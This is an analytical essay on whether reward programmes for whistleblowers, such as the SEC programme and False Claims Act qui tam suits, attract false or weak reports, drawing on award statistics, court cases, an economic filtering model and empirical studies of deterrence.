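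Awards are unevenly timed within a single year too. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Wang counted awards to 27 people by 10 August. The year's total was 65, so more than half of the awards came in roughly the last seven weeks. This late increase is unlikely to mean that informants had become more truthful.

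Many true tips can never earn an award, some because the sanctions fall below the $1 million threshold. If four of the accountant's colleagues had sent the same information a month after she did, the SEC might have had five true tips and paid for one. Investigators may also have the facts already, or may not use a tip. None of the main reasons the SEC lists for denying awards is a finding that the tip was false: the informant came forward only after investigators had asked about the subject, the information was not original, it did not lead to the successful action, or the claimant had not submitted it to the SEC as the law requires.

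A denied award is weak evidence that a tip was false, because people can claim awards only from actions that the SEC has won or settled. A lie about an innocent company normally produces no action, so the person who told it has no award to claim and is not among the 275. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports that in 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal of one man's claim in a dispute about the timing of his report. He had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme, but gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way.

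An award doesn't show that everything in a tip was true. An informant who alleges five violations can collect if the SEC proves one of them and the sanctions are large enough.

The rate also depends on how much the SEC is enforcing. In fiscal 2024 it brought 583 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $8.2 billion, according to Whistleblower Network News. In fiscal 2026 it brought 348 and obtained orders for $1.095 billion, according to the SEC (2026). Future awards must come from actions like these, so if awards fall over the next few years, less accurate tips will be only one possible explanation, and probably not the first to consider.

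### The claim that false reports are vanishingly rare

Lawyers who represent whistleblowers have instead used the SEC's figures to argue that rewards do not lead to frivolous complaints. *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting* (2024), by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (KKC), is the clearest example and presents two counts as proof.

The SEC had barred only five people in the history of the programme, against more than 42,000 tips since fiscal 2021. It barred them for frivolous award claims, which are requests for a share of the money from cases they had nothing to do with. One of the five had filed over 1,600 applications, none of them related to the action in question. Such claims are a nuisance for the staff who review them, but they are different from false tips. Someone who invents a story about a former employer, or sends thousands of worthless tips, would not be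 among the five if they never filed an award claim.

KKC's count is also already out of date. The SEC barred another five people in fiscal 2025 alone, as many as KKC had found since the programme began. Neither the earlier low count nor this increase is good evidence of how often people report falsely. The SEC may have had more serial claimants, or it may have become stricter with them.

KKC adds that nothing in the public record suggests the barred people used their frivolous disclosures to smear anyone. But the public record would rarely contain such evidence, because the law requires the SEC to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential and investigations of innocent companies often end without any announcement. The firm is less dismissive of the two heavy filers. Law360's *A Look At SEC CFTCs Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024), which is on KKC's website, acknowledges that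 their thousands of tips raise "important questions" about the SEC's controls.

KKC's second count concerns False Claims Act suits. Out of 15,964 suits filed between 1987 and 2023, it found 121 in which a defendant sought its legal fees from the relator and 43 in which the court awarded them. The firm reports those 43 as 0.0027% of suits, but the correct figure is 0.27%, which is still small.

Even the corrected figure doesn't measure how often reports are false, because a court can award these fees only if the government stayed out of the case, the defendant won, and the judge found the claim clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass. A relator who lied and then dropped the suit, or whose invented claim led to a settlement, would normally not be counted. The 43 cases show that courts occasionally find a suit abusive, but they set no useful upper limit on how many suits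 contain false allegations.

KKC is right that critics of rewards have not shown that false tips are common, but its evidence doesn't show that they are rare. The firm has a stake in the answer because its business is representing whistleblowers. Stephen Kohn, who co-wrote the research paper behind the article, also chairs the National Whistleblower Center, the advocacy group that rebutted the British regulators in 2018.

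### The missing statistic

Settling the argument would require knowing what share of tips turned out to be true, honestly mistaken, exaggerated, fabricated or impossible to resolve. The SEC could estimate this by investigating a random sample of tips as far as possible, including those it would normally set aside. A sample of 400 would give the share of true tips to within about five percentage points, if the staff could resolve nearly all 400. It would be too small to measure a rare category, such as fabrications, well, because if 1% of tips were fabricated, the sample would contain about four.

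This would require investigators to spend a lot of time on tips that looked hopeless. The results would also be hard to classify. Showing that the software company's sales were real would prove the accountant's tip false, but the SEC would still have to find out whether she knew it was false. The SEC has no reason to ask this about most mistaken tips, since it can close the matter either way.

The SEC could more easily publish its reasons for setting tips aside. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, runs its own reward programme, and its whistleblower office's annual reports give reasons for closing claims. One category covers allegations that are not specific, not credible or speculative. This is closer to a measure of tip quality than anything in the SEC's reports, but it could include both a taxpayer's former partner who invents a secret bank account and a bookkeeper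 who sincerely suspects tax evasion but can give no dates or amounts. A high number in this category would show that the IRS received many tips it couldn't use, but not how many of the informants had lied.

A more useful table would separate tips that were too vague to check from tips that investigators checked and found to be wrong. Either agency could publish this table without identifying anyone.

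### Penalties for lying to the SEC

People who fabricate tips risk prison as well as the loss of an award. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something that matters to its work is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, as is perjury. Anonymity protects them only partly, because the SEC's rules require anonymous informants to agree in advance that their lawyer will hand over the signed original of the form if the SEC suspects a deliberate falsehood.

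There is no published basis for estimating how often people face these penalties. The SEC does not give a number of prosecutions for false tips in its reports for fiscal 2024 or 2025. KKC does not cite a prosecution in its article either, although a few convictions would have supported its argument that the system deals with liars. Prosecutors may have brought cases that neither source mentions.

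That weakens the previous section's example, which assumed that the authorities would catch and punish 10% of fabricators whose reports failed. If the real chance is close to zero, the penalty hardly matters, however severe it is. With a 2% chance of success and no risk of punishment, the fabricator would find lying worthwhile at a reward of $1 million instead of $1.98 million. The honest insider needs $800,000, so the range of rewards that attract only her would shrink by more than four fifths. If the SEC seldom prosecutes liars, it has to rely almost entirely on its investigators to keep a false report's chance of success low.

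### Thin staffing, private lawyers and secrecy

The legal scholar Alexander Platt argues in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* that the SEC has too few people to deal with the tips it receives, that it has come to depend on private law firms to pick out the good ones, and that the public can see very little of how this works.

The published staffing figures are consistent with his first point but don't prove it. According to the SEC, the whistleblower office had a chief, three supervisors, 18 other lawyers and a handful of support staff in September 2024. It received 396 applications for awards that year. But these staff decide on claims, while a separate office sorts tips. A shortage in that second office would be most likely to leave a true report unread, and the SEC's report doesn't give its size. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, has since said the agency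 has to "do more with less".

Relying on private lawyers helps screen out inaccurate tips. A firm that takes a share of any award loses money on a client whose claims don't hold up, so it will question the client and ask for documents before filing, at no cost to the SEC. But firms also choose cases by the size of the likely award. Suppose a firm takes 30% of its clients' awards. A case in which the SEC collects $1.1 million can bring it at most $99,000, while one worth $100 million can bring it up to $9 million. A firm might sensibly reject the smaller case even if the evidence were excellent. If the SEC's staff then give less attention to tips that arrive without a lawyer, an honest employee with a modest case may struggle to get either a lawyer or the SEC to consider it.

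The SEC requires a lawyer only for anonymous informants who want an award, and anyone can use the portal. But Platt objects to how an overloaded agency behaves in practice, and the formal rule only partly answers that objection.

The SEC has a stronger reply on secrecy, because federal law forbids it to disclose information that could reveal a whistleblower's identity. Its published orders therefore usually leave out the name of the enforcement action and the percentage awarded, which colleagues could use to work out who had reported. An employee who doubted that protection might never come forward. Claimants who lose can also go to court, so the SEC's decisions are not entirely unchecked.

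Confidentiality does not explain why the SEC publishes so few totals, because it could report how many tips came from people with lawyers, and how often those tips led to an investigation compared with the rest, without exposing anyone. It has recently published less. Its fiscal 2024 report included the number of award applications, the split between insiders and outsiders, and how many of the whistleblowers who received awards had caused the SEC to open an investigation (27) or had helped with one already open (20). The fiscal 2025 report had none of these figures, and Smoak found that the fiscal 2026 report also gave few details.

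Kohn, a lawyer for whistleblowers, told Wang that the SEC makes small awards and uses "overly technical denials", which he thinks will discourage senior executives from reporting. If he is right, the programme's strictness protects accuracy less than it might seem to. Denying awards over procedural mistakes lowers the expected reward for honest insiders but does nothing in particular to deter fabricators, whose tips would seldom have reached the award stage.

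### Are AI-written tips adding to the load?

Chatbots make it quicker to write a long, plausible complaint, so some people probably use them to write tips, but nobody knows whether this explains any of the recent increase. The SEC does not mention AI-written tips in its reports for fiscal 2024 or 2025, and it hasn't said how the two heavy filers produce theirs. Tips from everyone else rose 37% while chatbots were spreading, but that is weak evidence because the rise could have many other causes.

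Mass filing does not depend on AI. On 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the SEC barred the claimant who had filed over 1,600 award applications.

In the worked example, the fabricator spent $20,000 inventing a report. If AI cut this to $1,000 and everything else stayed the same, he would find lying worthwhile at a reward of about $1.03 million instead of $1.98 million. Much of the $20,000 might have gone on forging documents or learning enough accounting to sound convincing, and AI can help with both.

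It would probably harm the sorting of tips more than their investigation. An official who reads a tip for a few minutes has to judge it partly by its detail, and inventing names, dates and contract numbers used to take some effort but now takes almost none. An investigator who asks the bank for the matching payment will still find that there isn't one, but that takes time that could have gone to a true report.

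Chatbots can also help honest informants. Someone who knows about a real fraud but writes poorly, or doesn't know which facts matter to a securities regulator, may get a tip through the SEC's initial screening that would otherwise have failed. The SEC would then learn less from how well a tip is written and would need to rely more on evidence that is harder to produce, such as original records and answers to follow-up questions.

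## How False Claims Act lawsuits filter whistleblowers' claims

An informant can send the SEC a tip at almost no cost, but only the SEC can act on it. A relator who sues under the False Claims Act must pay for a lawsuit or find a lawyer who will, but she can take it to trial even if the Justice Department declines to join. The cost discourages people with weak evidence. The relator's right to continue alone allows true claims, and some false ones, to proceed after the government turns them down.

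### One suit, from filing to appeal

In 2019 a doctor named Clarissa Zafirov sued her employer, Florida Medical Associates, and several related companies, alleging that they had knowingly sent false diagnosis codes to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to get more money than it owed them. Branch (2026), a federal appeals judge, recounts what happened to the suit in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*.

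Relators commonly hire a lawyer who works for a share of the award and earns nothing if the suit fails. This lawyer is the first outsider to test the claim. The award can be large because the Act makes defendants pay triple the government's losses. If false billing codes had cost Medicare $10 million (an invented figure), the defendants would owe $30 million plus penalties. The relator would receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the Justice Department took over the suit and won, or $7.5 million to $9 million if she won alone.

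The lawyer files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret from the public and the defendants, and gives the government the evidence behind it. The Justice Department then has 60 days to investigate, but it often asks for more time and gets it. The cyclist Floyd Landis sued Lance Armstrong in June 2010, alleging that Armstrong's team had taken sponsorship money from the US Postal Service while doping. The department did not join the suit until February 2013, according to *Noise Reduction*, Casey and Niblett's law review article on how such suits screen information. The seal spares an innocent company bad publicity during the investigation, although investigators may at first hear only the whistleblower's side.

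The Justice Department declined to take over Zafirov's suit, so she continued alone. In 2024, the defendants argued that the Constitution did not allow her to sue on the government's behalf. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it in September 2026. Seven years after she filed the suit, no court has decided whether the diagnosis codes were false.

The department can also ask a judge to dismiss a suit it has declined. Brook Jackson's suit challenged the scientific integrity of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, which her employer had helped to run. The department first declined the suit, then moved to dismiss it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be a heavy burden to litigate. Only the first of these reasons concerns whether Jackson was right. On 13 November 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal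 in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, an opinion by Willett (2026). Under a 2023 Supreme Court decision, judges must grant the department's requests to dismiss in all but the most exceptional cases, so such a dismissal does not mean the court found the relator's claims false.

### Rules that stop a suit early

Federal court rules require anyone who alleges fraud to describe it in detail. A complaint that a clinic "inflates its bills" will probably fail, while one that identifies a scan, the date of the bill and the patient who never had the scan has a much better chance. This rule filters out vague rumours, but it can block a true claim from a nurse who knows that the clinic never did the scans but has no access to its billing records. Someone who knows the business well can also invent the details for a false allegation.

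The first-to-file rule blocks a second relator from suing over the same facts while the first suit is pending. This stops people from copying a colleague's claim to get a share of the money, but it also pressures relators to file quickly. A billing clerk who spends three months checking her suspicions may find that a less careful colleague has already sued.

The public-disclosure bar generally stops people from suing over information that is already public, unless they were its original source. Casey and Niblett note that the Supreme Court has applied it to a relator who relied on documents obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The government can prevent dismissal on this ground by objecting. Like the first-to-file rule, the bar depends on whether a claim is new, so it can block an accurate claim built entirely on newspaper reports and let through an insider's false one.

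Judges can also make a relator pay the defendant's legal fees for a frivolous suit, but they appear to do so rarely, based on Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's count. For most relators and their lawyers, the more serious risk is losing the money they spend on their own case.

### How costs can separate strong claims from weak ones

Casey and Niblett argue that this spending makes claims more accurate. In their model, 1,000 companies each have a government contract, and 100 of them could gain $6 million by committing fraud. A company caught committing fraud pays $20 million. The government can afford only 50 investigations, so if it chooses companies at random, each fraudulent one has a 5% chance of being caught. The expected penalty is then $1 million, which is less than the $6 million gain, so all 100 commit fraud.

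Now suppose the government receives 500 tips, of which 100 are accurate, and cannot tell them apart. It can investigate one tip in ten, so it catches ten of the 100 fraudulent companies. The expected penalty rises only to $2 million, so fraud is still profitable. (The article gives $4 million because it mistakenly uses the share of investigations that find fraud, 20%, instead of a fraudulent company's chance of being caught, 10%.) If the government instead received just 50 tips, each from an employee of a different fraudulent company and backed by strong evidence, it could investigate them all. A fraudulent company would then face a 50% chance of a $20 million penalty, and fraud would no longer be profitable.

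To get this result, the government needs a reward that attracts only employees with strong evidence. As in the earlier worked example, an employee reports if her expected reward exceeds her personal cost, c. With a chance of success p and damages D, her share of the damages, r, must be large enough:

r > c ÷ (p × D)

In the model, reporting costs everyone $250,000. Employees with strong evidence are certain to win, while those with weak evidence have a 10% chance. Those with strong evidence therefore report if their share is above 1.25%, while those with weak evidence need more than 12.5%. A 10% reward attracts only strong claims, but a 25% reward attracts both.

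The False Claims Act usually pays relators 15 to 30%, which on these figures would attract everyone. Casey and Niblett's answer is that a lawsuit adds a cost, k, that falls mainly on people who lose. An employee then reports if

r > (c + (1 − p) × k) ÷ (p × D)

The table shows what happens if losing costs an extra $500,000, a figure chosen here for illustration.

| | Share needed with strong evidence | Share needed with weak evidence |
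|---|---|---|
| Reporting costs nothing | Any | Any |
| Reporting costs $250,000 | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| Reporting costs $250,000, and losing costs another $500,000 | 1.25% | 35% |

The extra cost makes weak claims not worth bringing, even for a 30% reward, without deterring anyone who is sure to win. The first row illustrates Casey and Niblett's criticism of the SEC programme. If the SEC makes reporting free and anonymous, any reward attracts people with weak evidence as well as strong. They suggest that overloaded staff then overlook good tips, as the SEC did even before Dodd-Frank, when Harry Markopolos spent nine years warning it about Bernard Madoff.

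If the SEC asked informants for a deposit and kept it when a tip failed, it would have a reason to reject good tips. A court would then have to supervise the SEC's decisions, and the process would start to resemble a qui tam suit.

The model also predicts that raising rewards can lower the quality of claims, which economists have tested using appeals-court rulings that raised relators' incentives.

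Several of the model's assumptions favour lawsuits. Casey and Niblett assume that an agency cannot sort plausible tips without a full investigation, although SEC staff do some sorting. They also assume that the relator bears the cost of losing, when a lawyer working for a share of the award usually carries much of the legal cost. Much of the filtering then depends on the lawyer's judgement, which they mention but leave out of their analysis. Relators can also limit their losses by dropping a suit once the government declines to join it, if the court and the Attorney General consent.

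The model mainly addresses weak evidence, not lying. Casey and Niblett assume in a footnote that the authorities can easily identify fabricated claims and that penalties will deter people from making them. This is more plausible for some lies than others. Investigators can compare a forged bill with the one Medicare actually paid, because the government receives the bills in a False Claims Act case. A forged email in which a manager orders staff to overcharge is harder to expose, because investigators need the company's own records to check it. The email may matter more, because the Act punishes only false claims that a company makes knowingly.

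### What happens when the government declines

The outcomes of past suits look like strong evidence that the filter works. By September 2009 the Justice Department had taken over 1,134 qui tam suits (about 22%) and declined 3,920, according to figures from the legal scholar David Kwok that Casey and Niblett quote. Of the suits it took over, 95% ended in a win or settlement, compared with 6% of those it declined.

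The share of declined suits that were false may be lower than 94%. The department has far more lawyers and investigators than a relator, and Casey and Niblett acknowledge that its success may partly reflect skill in court. Its choices may also depend on who the relator's lawyer is. They cite research by the legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom, who found that former Justice Department prosecutors were far more likely than other relators' lawyers to persuade the department to intervene. Former prosecutors may choose better cases, or the department may trust them more.

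Many relators also have good financial reasons to abandon a declined suit. Suppose the relator's law firm in the $30 million example above keeps 40% of her award, spends $150,000 on filing the suit, and would need another $1 million to take it to trial without the government. At the 2009 rates, the department has about a 21% chance of taking over the suit and winning. That chance is worth about $500,000 to the firm, more than the $150,000 it spends on filing, so an average case is worth filing. If the department declines, a win would bring the firm about $3.3 million, so it needs a 30% chance of success to justify the trial. A firm that put the chance at 20% would drop the suit, even if it believed the relator and only doubted that it could prove the fraud.

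By this arithmetic, lawyers screen large claims lightly before filing, because the government may take over the work, and much more strictly after it declines to do so.

The 2009 figures are also out of date. According to figures in the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*, declined suits produced less than $500 million in settlements and judgments in the 23 fiscal years through 2009, and about $7.4 billion in the 16 years since. The table shows the last four years.

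| Fiscal year | New qui tam suits | Settlements and judgments, government intervened | Settlements and judgments, government declined | Awards to relators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 660 | $807 million | $1.20 billion | $500 million |
| 2023 | 712 | $2.03 billion | $500 million | $486 million |
| 2024 | 980 | $2.32 billion | $312 million | $479 million |
| 2025 | 1,297 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion | $330 million |

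Declined suits accounted for $2.29 billion, or 43%, of the $5.3 billion from qui tam cases in fiscal 2025, but the government has yet to collect most of that $2.29 billion. Two judgments make up about $1.9 billion of it, according to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* by the TAF Coalition, an advocacy group that champions declined suits. Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, appealed the $1.6 billion judgment against it, and the pharmacy business CVS Caremark appealed the other, for $290 million. Relators receive a share only of money that the government collects, which helps explain why total awards fell in a record year. Relators in declined suits received $44 million, or about 2% of the $2.29 billion, although the Act entitles them to at least 25% of what the government eventually collects.

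The Janssen case is still good evidence that a declined claim can be strong. The relators alleged that the company had promoted drugs for unapproved uses, and a jury found in their favour after the government declined to take over the suit. The appeal could overturn the verdict, for reasons that may or may not concern the facts.

### Nuisance settlements and relators who cannot afford to lose

Critics of qui tam suits worry that innocent companies will pay to settle them. Suppose a company expects to spend $3 million defending a declined suit and sees a 5% chance of wrongly losing $30 million. Trial has an expected cost of $4.5 million, so the company expects to save money by settling for anything less. The relator may be bluffing about going to trial, because her own lawyers would expect to lose money on a case with a 5% chance of success, but the company cannot be sure.

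Judging by Kwok's figures, this probably did not happen often before 2009. Of the suits the government declined, 6% succeeded, including those that settled, so even if every one of these was a nuisance suit, the other 94% brought the government nothing. The figures would not include a company that paid only to settle the relator's separate claim for retaliation. They also provide little evidence about suits the government took over. An innocent company has more reason to settle those suits because it faces a much stronger opponent, so their 95% success rate does not measure how often the allegations were true.

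The costs can also keep out people with true claims. Real courts are less predictable than the court in Casey and Niblett's model, where a relator with strong evidence always wins. Suppose a relator has a 60% chance of winning $20 million for the government, reporting costs her $250,000, and losing would cost her another $500,000. At a 25% share, her expected reward is $3 million, well above her expected costs of $450,000. She also has a 40% chance of losing $750,000, which would bankrupt most people, though a wealthy relator with the same evidence could afford to sue.

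Casey and Niblett accept that the cost of suing may deter people who have strong evidence but dislike risk. They also accept that an insider who understands a fraud may still misjudge her chances in court. A lawyer who works for a share of the award removes much of the legal cost, but the whistleblower still risks her career and must find a firm that thinks her claim is large enough to pursue.

They also concede that cost does a poor job of filtering out claims motivated by revenge, because a whistleblower may enjoy seeing a former employer punished even if the evidence is weak.

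### Outsiders who search public data

The number of new suits rose by 38% in fiscal 2024 and 32% in fiscal 2025. Much of the increase came from people known as data miners, who look for signs of fraud in public records and have never worked for the companies they sue. Law360's *AI Data Mining Is Changing FCA Enforcement* (2026) explains that they often have no first-hand knowledge of the company.

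Data miners have filed more than 45% of all qui tam complaints since fiscal 2024, according to a Department of Justice document from April 2026. If that share applies to the 2,277 suits filed in fiscal 2024 and 2025, other relators filed at most about 1,250, or 625 a year. From 2015 to 2023, all relators together filed an average of about 660 a year. The department has not published a breakdown by year, but employees and other insiders appear to be suing about as often as before, with data miners accounting for nearly all the growth.

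The subjects of the suits are consistent with this. About 70% of the increase in fiscal 2025 came from suits outside health care and defence. Data miners have been particularly active in suits over pandemic relief, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Launches FOCUS Initiative* (2026). The firm also counted more than 780 new suits of all kinds in fiscal 2026 by early May, a pace of roughly 1,300 a year.

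Nobody has published a figure for how many data miners use AI. The TAF Coalition calls them "AI-powered", and Crowell & Moring expects the spread of AI to encourage more people to try data mining. AI probably makes it easier to compare large sets of records, but people can search a database for odd patterns without it.

Data miners also typically err by misreading public records, not by inventing facts as a dishonest employee might. Suppose a company received a pandemic loan after reporting 40 employees, but another public record lists only four. A data miner might conclude that the company lied, when the second record covers only one of its offices. Anyone can check the two records, but the data miner doesn't know what happened inside the company, including whether a false statement was deliberate.

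Casey and Niblett's filter works badly on data miners' claims. A data miner has no job to lose at the company, and he can use the same software to prepare hundreds of suits. If a suit cost him only $50,000 to file and had a 10% chance of winning $20 million, he would need a 2.5% share of the award to break even on average. Casey and Niblett argue more generally that in shareholder lawsuits based on public information, higher costs cannot separate people who know a claim is strong from people who know it is weak if nobody involved has private evidence. Lawyers instead file many suits and hope that one brings a large award. A skilled data miner is a partial exception, because a careful analysis can reveal something that nobody else has noticed.

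The Justice Department has responded by trying to judge the quality of data miners' methods. In April 2026 it launched FOCUS (Fraud Oversight through Careful Use of Statistics), an initiative that offers data miners meetings with its fraud lawyers. The department says data miners should be ready to explain how they validate their findings, and that it will give priority to those who investigate thoroughly before filing (Department of Justice, 2026). Crowell & Moring reports that the department also wants them to rule out innocent explanations and show evidence that a company acted knowingly. The law firm Saul Ewing interprets the initiative to mean that weaker submissions will get less attention.

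This advice suggests that officials have seen too many poorly researched complaints, though they also describe the best data miners as a source of valuable leads. They have not said how many data miners' suits they take over or how many turn out to be wrong. The department has some further control through the public-disclosure bar, because it can choose which data miners' suits to save from dismissal.

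### The constitutional challenge

The defendants in Zafirov's case want the courts to end all qui tam suits. The trial judge ruled in 2024 that relators exercise so much government power that they count as officers of the United States. Under the Constitution, the President or another authorised official must appoint such officers. The appeals court disagreed on 1 September 2026. Branch reasoned that an officer holds a continuing position, whereas a relator's role lasts for one case, brings at most one payment and cannot pass to someone else.

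The appeals court sent two other arguments back to the trial judge. One is that the President has too little control over relators to ensure that they enforce the law properly. The other is that the Constitution gives only the President the power to enforce federal law, so Congress cannot share it with private people. The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant government authority, which leaves the challengers some hope, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

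Every federal appeals court to rule on whether these suits are constitutional has upheld them, and on 18 May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge in a case against the drug company Eli Lilly, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had urged the justices to strike the suits down. But three of the nine justices have said that the constitutional arguments against the suits deserve consideration in a suitable case. Janssen has raised these arguments in its appeal against the $1.6 billion judgment, and the appeals court has since referred the case to mediation. *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, by the law firm Dinsmore, also mentions a pending case in the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Some of that court's judges have said they are willing to reconsider the question.

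If the challengers eventually win, the Justice Department could still sue companies for fraud, and employees could still send it tips. But the Act pays only people who sue, so Congress would have to create a new reward for tips, probably one much like the SEC's. Informants would no longer have to back their claims with an expensive lawsuit, and the department would have to sort the strong claims from the weak by itself. If it turned down a true claim, the employee who made it could no longer sue the company on the government's behalf.

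## Whether larger rewards bring weaker cases: evidence from real programmes

In Casey and Niblett's model, a 10% share of the damages attracts only employees with strong evidence, while a 25% share also attracts those with weak evidence. Testing this in practice requires similar informants who face different rewards for reasons unrelated to the strength of their cases. Comparing large awards with small ones does not work, because an award is a share of what the government collects, so only successful cases produce one. An ideal experiment would double informants' shares in a randomly chosen half of the country. Nobody has run one, but American courts have unintentionally created similar conditions.

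### Three rulings that raised relators' rewards

The 94 federal trial courts belong to 12 regional circuits, each with an appeals court whose rulings bind the trial courts below it. A ruling can therefore make False Claims Act suits more lucrative in California but not in New York. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used three such rulings to study 5,138 suits that relators filed between 1994 and 2012.

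In 1994 the appeals court for the western states decided that the Justice Department could influence a settlement only if it had joined the suit. This let a relator and a company agree to a larger settlement in return for a wider release from later claims. In 2002 the appeals court for part of the Midwest let relators recover more than their original complaint had claimed. A 2007 decision in the circuit that includes Illinois allowed penalties far larger than the government's losses. Average settlements rose in the affected courts after the rulings, which supports the assumption that relators there could expect more money.

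The authors compared the change in each affected court with the change over the same years in courts elsewhere. They also took each ruling separately and compared the courts it affected with courts that none of the three rulings affected.

| | Average across courts and years | Change after a ruling, main estimate | Change, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits filed | 2.9 a year | +6.9% | +10.7% |
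| Length of the department's investigation | 409 days | +36.5% | +39.7% |
| Share the department joined | 18.0% | +3.2 points | +5.2 points |
| Share that settled | 18.5% | +3.0 points | +1.9 points |

The last two shares and the average length of the department's investigations all rose. All three should have fallen if the extra suits had been mostly worthless. Dey and colleagues conclude that larger rewards do not mainly bring in suits without merit. They also found no fall in the proportion of employees who had raised the problem inside the company before suing.

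In the main version, the estimate for the number of suits is the least certain, being statistically significant only at the 10% level. This means that chance alone would produce a result this large up to one time in ten. The estimates in the other three rows are much firmer in the main version, but in the second version they are significant only at the 10% level.

### Other reasons why more suits succeeded

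The increases in the last two rows are suspiciously large. Suppose an affected court would have received 100 suits without the ruling, of which 18.5 would have settled. After the ruling it receives 106.9. If the additional 6.9 were all worthless, the share that settled would fall only to 17.3%. A rise to 21.5% means that about 23 suits settled, or 4.5 more than before. If the original 100 fared as they would have without the ruling, about 65% of the additional suits must have settled, more than three times the usual rate. Larger rewards may have brought in some good cases, but it is hard to believe they were that much better than the ones people were already filing, so something else probably changed too.

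One possible explanation is that companies will pay more to settle when they could lose more at trial. The innocent company in the previous section would pay up to $4.5 million to avoid a trial, and up to $6 million if a ruling doubled what it could lose, even though the evidence against it was just as weak. Relators' lawyers would also persist for longer. The law firm in that section needed a 30% chance of success to take a declined suit to trial, but would need only a 15% chance if the award doubled. More suits would then settle without any change in how many were true.

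The Justice Department may also have changed its behaviour. After the 1994 ruling, it had to join a suit to have any say over the settlement, and Dey and colleagues note that this could have led it to join more suits in the western states. To check whether officials were driving the results, they looked at False Claims Act suits that the department brings without a relator, and found significantly smaller effects. This is evidence against a general increase in enforcement, but it cannot rule out that the ruling led the department to join more relators' suits, because the department never needs to join a suit that it brought itself.

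The way the study treats years without suits could also have produced much of the increase in the share of suits that settled. The data cover 94 courts over 19 years, and in at least a quarter of these court-years nobody filed a suit. The study appears to count the settled share in those years as zero. Suppose the rulings' only effect was to bring a single suit to one in ten of all court-years, each of which would otherwise have had none. On the study's logarithmic scale, this would appear as a 6.9% increase in suits. If a quarter of the new suits settled, which is about the normal rate, the average settled share would rise by 2.5 points, most of the reported 3.0, even though the new suits were no better than the old ones. Counting years without suits as zero could also account for the whole increase in the length of investigations.

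This explanation still requires some of the new suits to have succeeded, since the share would have stayed at zero if they had all been worthless. But the test was less demanding than it looks, because a worthless suit in a year with no other suits could not lower the share.

The paper has two smaller problems. Its data omit about 2,500 suits from the period, roughly a third of the total, because they were still secret when the Justice Department released its list. It also describes the 2007 decision as an appeals-court ruling, but it cites a trial court in Illinois, whose decisions do not bind other courts.

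The study's most reliable finding may be that suits rose only modestly, by roughly 7 to 11%, when relators' prospects improved. The evidence on quality is weaker, but it is more consistent with the extra suits being about as good as the existing ones than with their being mostly worthless. The study does not show what would happen if a legislature introduced rewards where there had been none. The False Claims Act already paid 15 to 30% before any of these rulings, enough in Casey and Niblett's model to attract people with weak evidence, so many of the weakest cases may already have been among the existing suits.

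### Fewer than 30% of the suits settled

In an earlier draft, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) were more worried about weak cases. They reported that only 30% of suits settled and said this raised the concern that rewards "trigger many meritless allegations". In the final version, they give a similar figure and say that most suits seem to lack either merit or strong enough evidence, but they disagree with the critics. These positions are compatible because a programme can attract many weak cases at every level of reward without the proportion of weak cases rising with the reward.

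The 30% figure alone does not show that the other 70% were false. In one suit from the sample, a researcher alleged that colleagues at a Florida university had falsified data. The university opened an inquiry and dismissed him, and almost four years after he sued, the Justice Department declined to join. The lack of a settlement does not show whether the data were genuine. As the previous section explained, relators also abandon true claims, and companies sometimes settle false ones.

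Comparisons within the sample are more informative than the overall rate. About 27% of employees' claims settled, against 15% of customers' and 13% of contractors'. This is consistent with people who have better access to the facts making more accurate claims, although employees may also find better lawyers. Among employees who had not first reported internally, 31% of claims settled, compared with 25% among those who had, even though critics of rewards often suspect employees who go straight to the authorities of chasing money.

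### Do rewards reduce fraud?

Several researchers have asked whether companies commit less fraud once their employees can earn a reward, which avoids the problem of judging individual reports. Many American states have their own versions of the False Claims Act, and under some of them a company that lies to its shareholders may also be defrauding the state if the state's pension fund owns its shares. A company in Texas can therefore become exposed to another state's reward law when that state's pension fund buys its shares. Lee, an accounting researcher, compared companies that became exposed between 1987 and 2010 with companies that did not, and estimated that exposure reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%.

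She found a similar effect for the SEC programme, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* She compared companies that first faced a whistleblower reward in 2011 with companies that state laws already covered. Audit fees also fell by about 5% for clients newly exposed to the state laws, which suggests that auditors thought fraud had become less likely.

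Berger and Lee later produced larger estimates in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, putting the reduction in fraud at 11.5% for the state laws and 12 to 22% for the SEC programme. If about 11% of large listed companies are committing fraud, an estimate they take from other economists, the middle of the SEC range would mean that the programme deters nearly 2% of such companies from fraud. They also found that state laws deterred more fraud where they offered whistleblowers more money, which is some of the most direct evidence that the size of the reward matters.

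These figures are based on formulas that flag warning signs in a company's accounts, such as inflated sales or overstated stock, rather than on counts of actual frauds, which nobody can observe in full. Managers who feared a whistleblower might have made their accounts look less suspicious without becoming more honest. The SEC programme also began alongside new protections from retaliation, so the rewards may not explain the whole effect.

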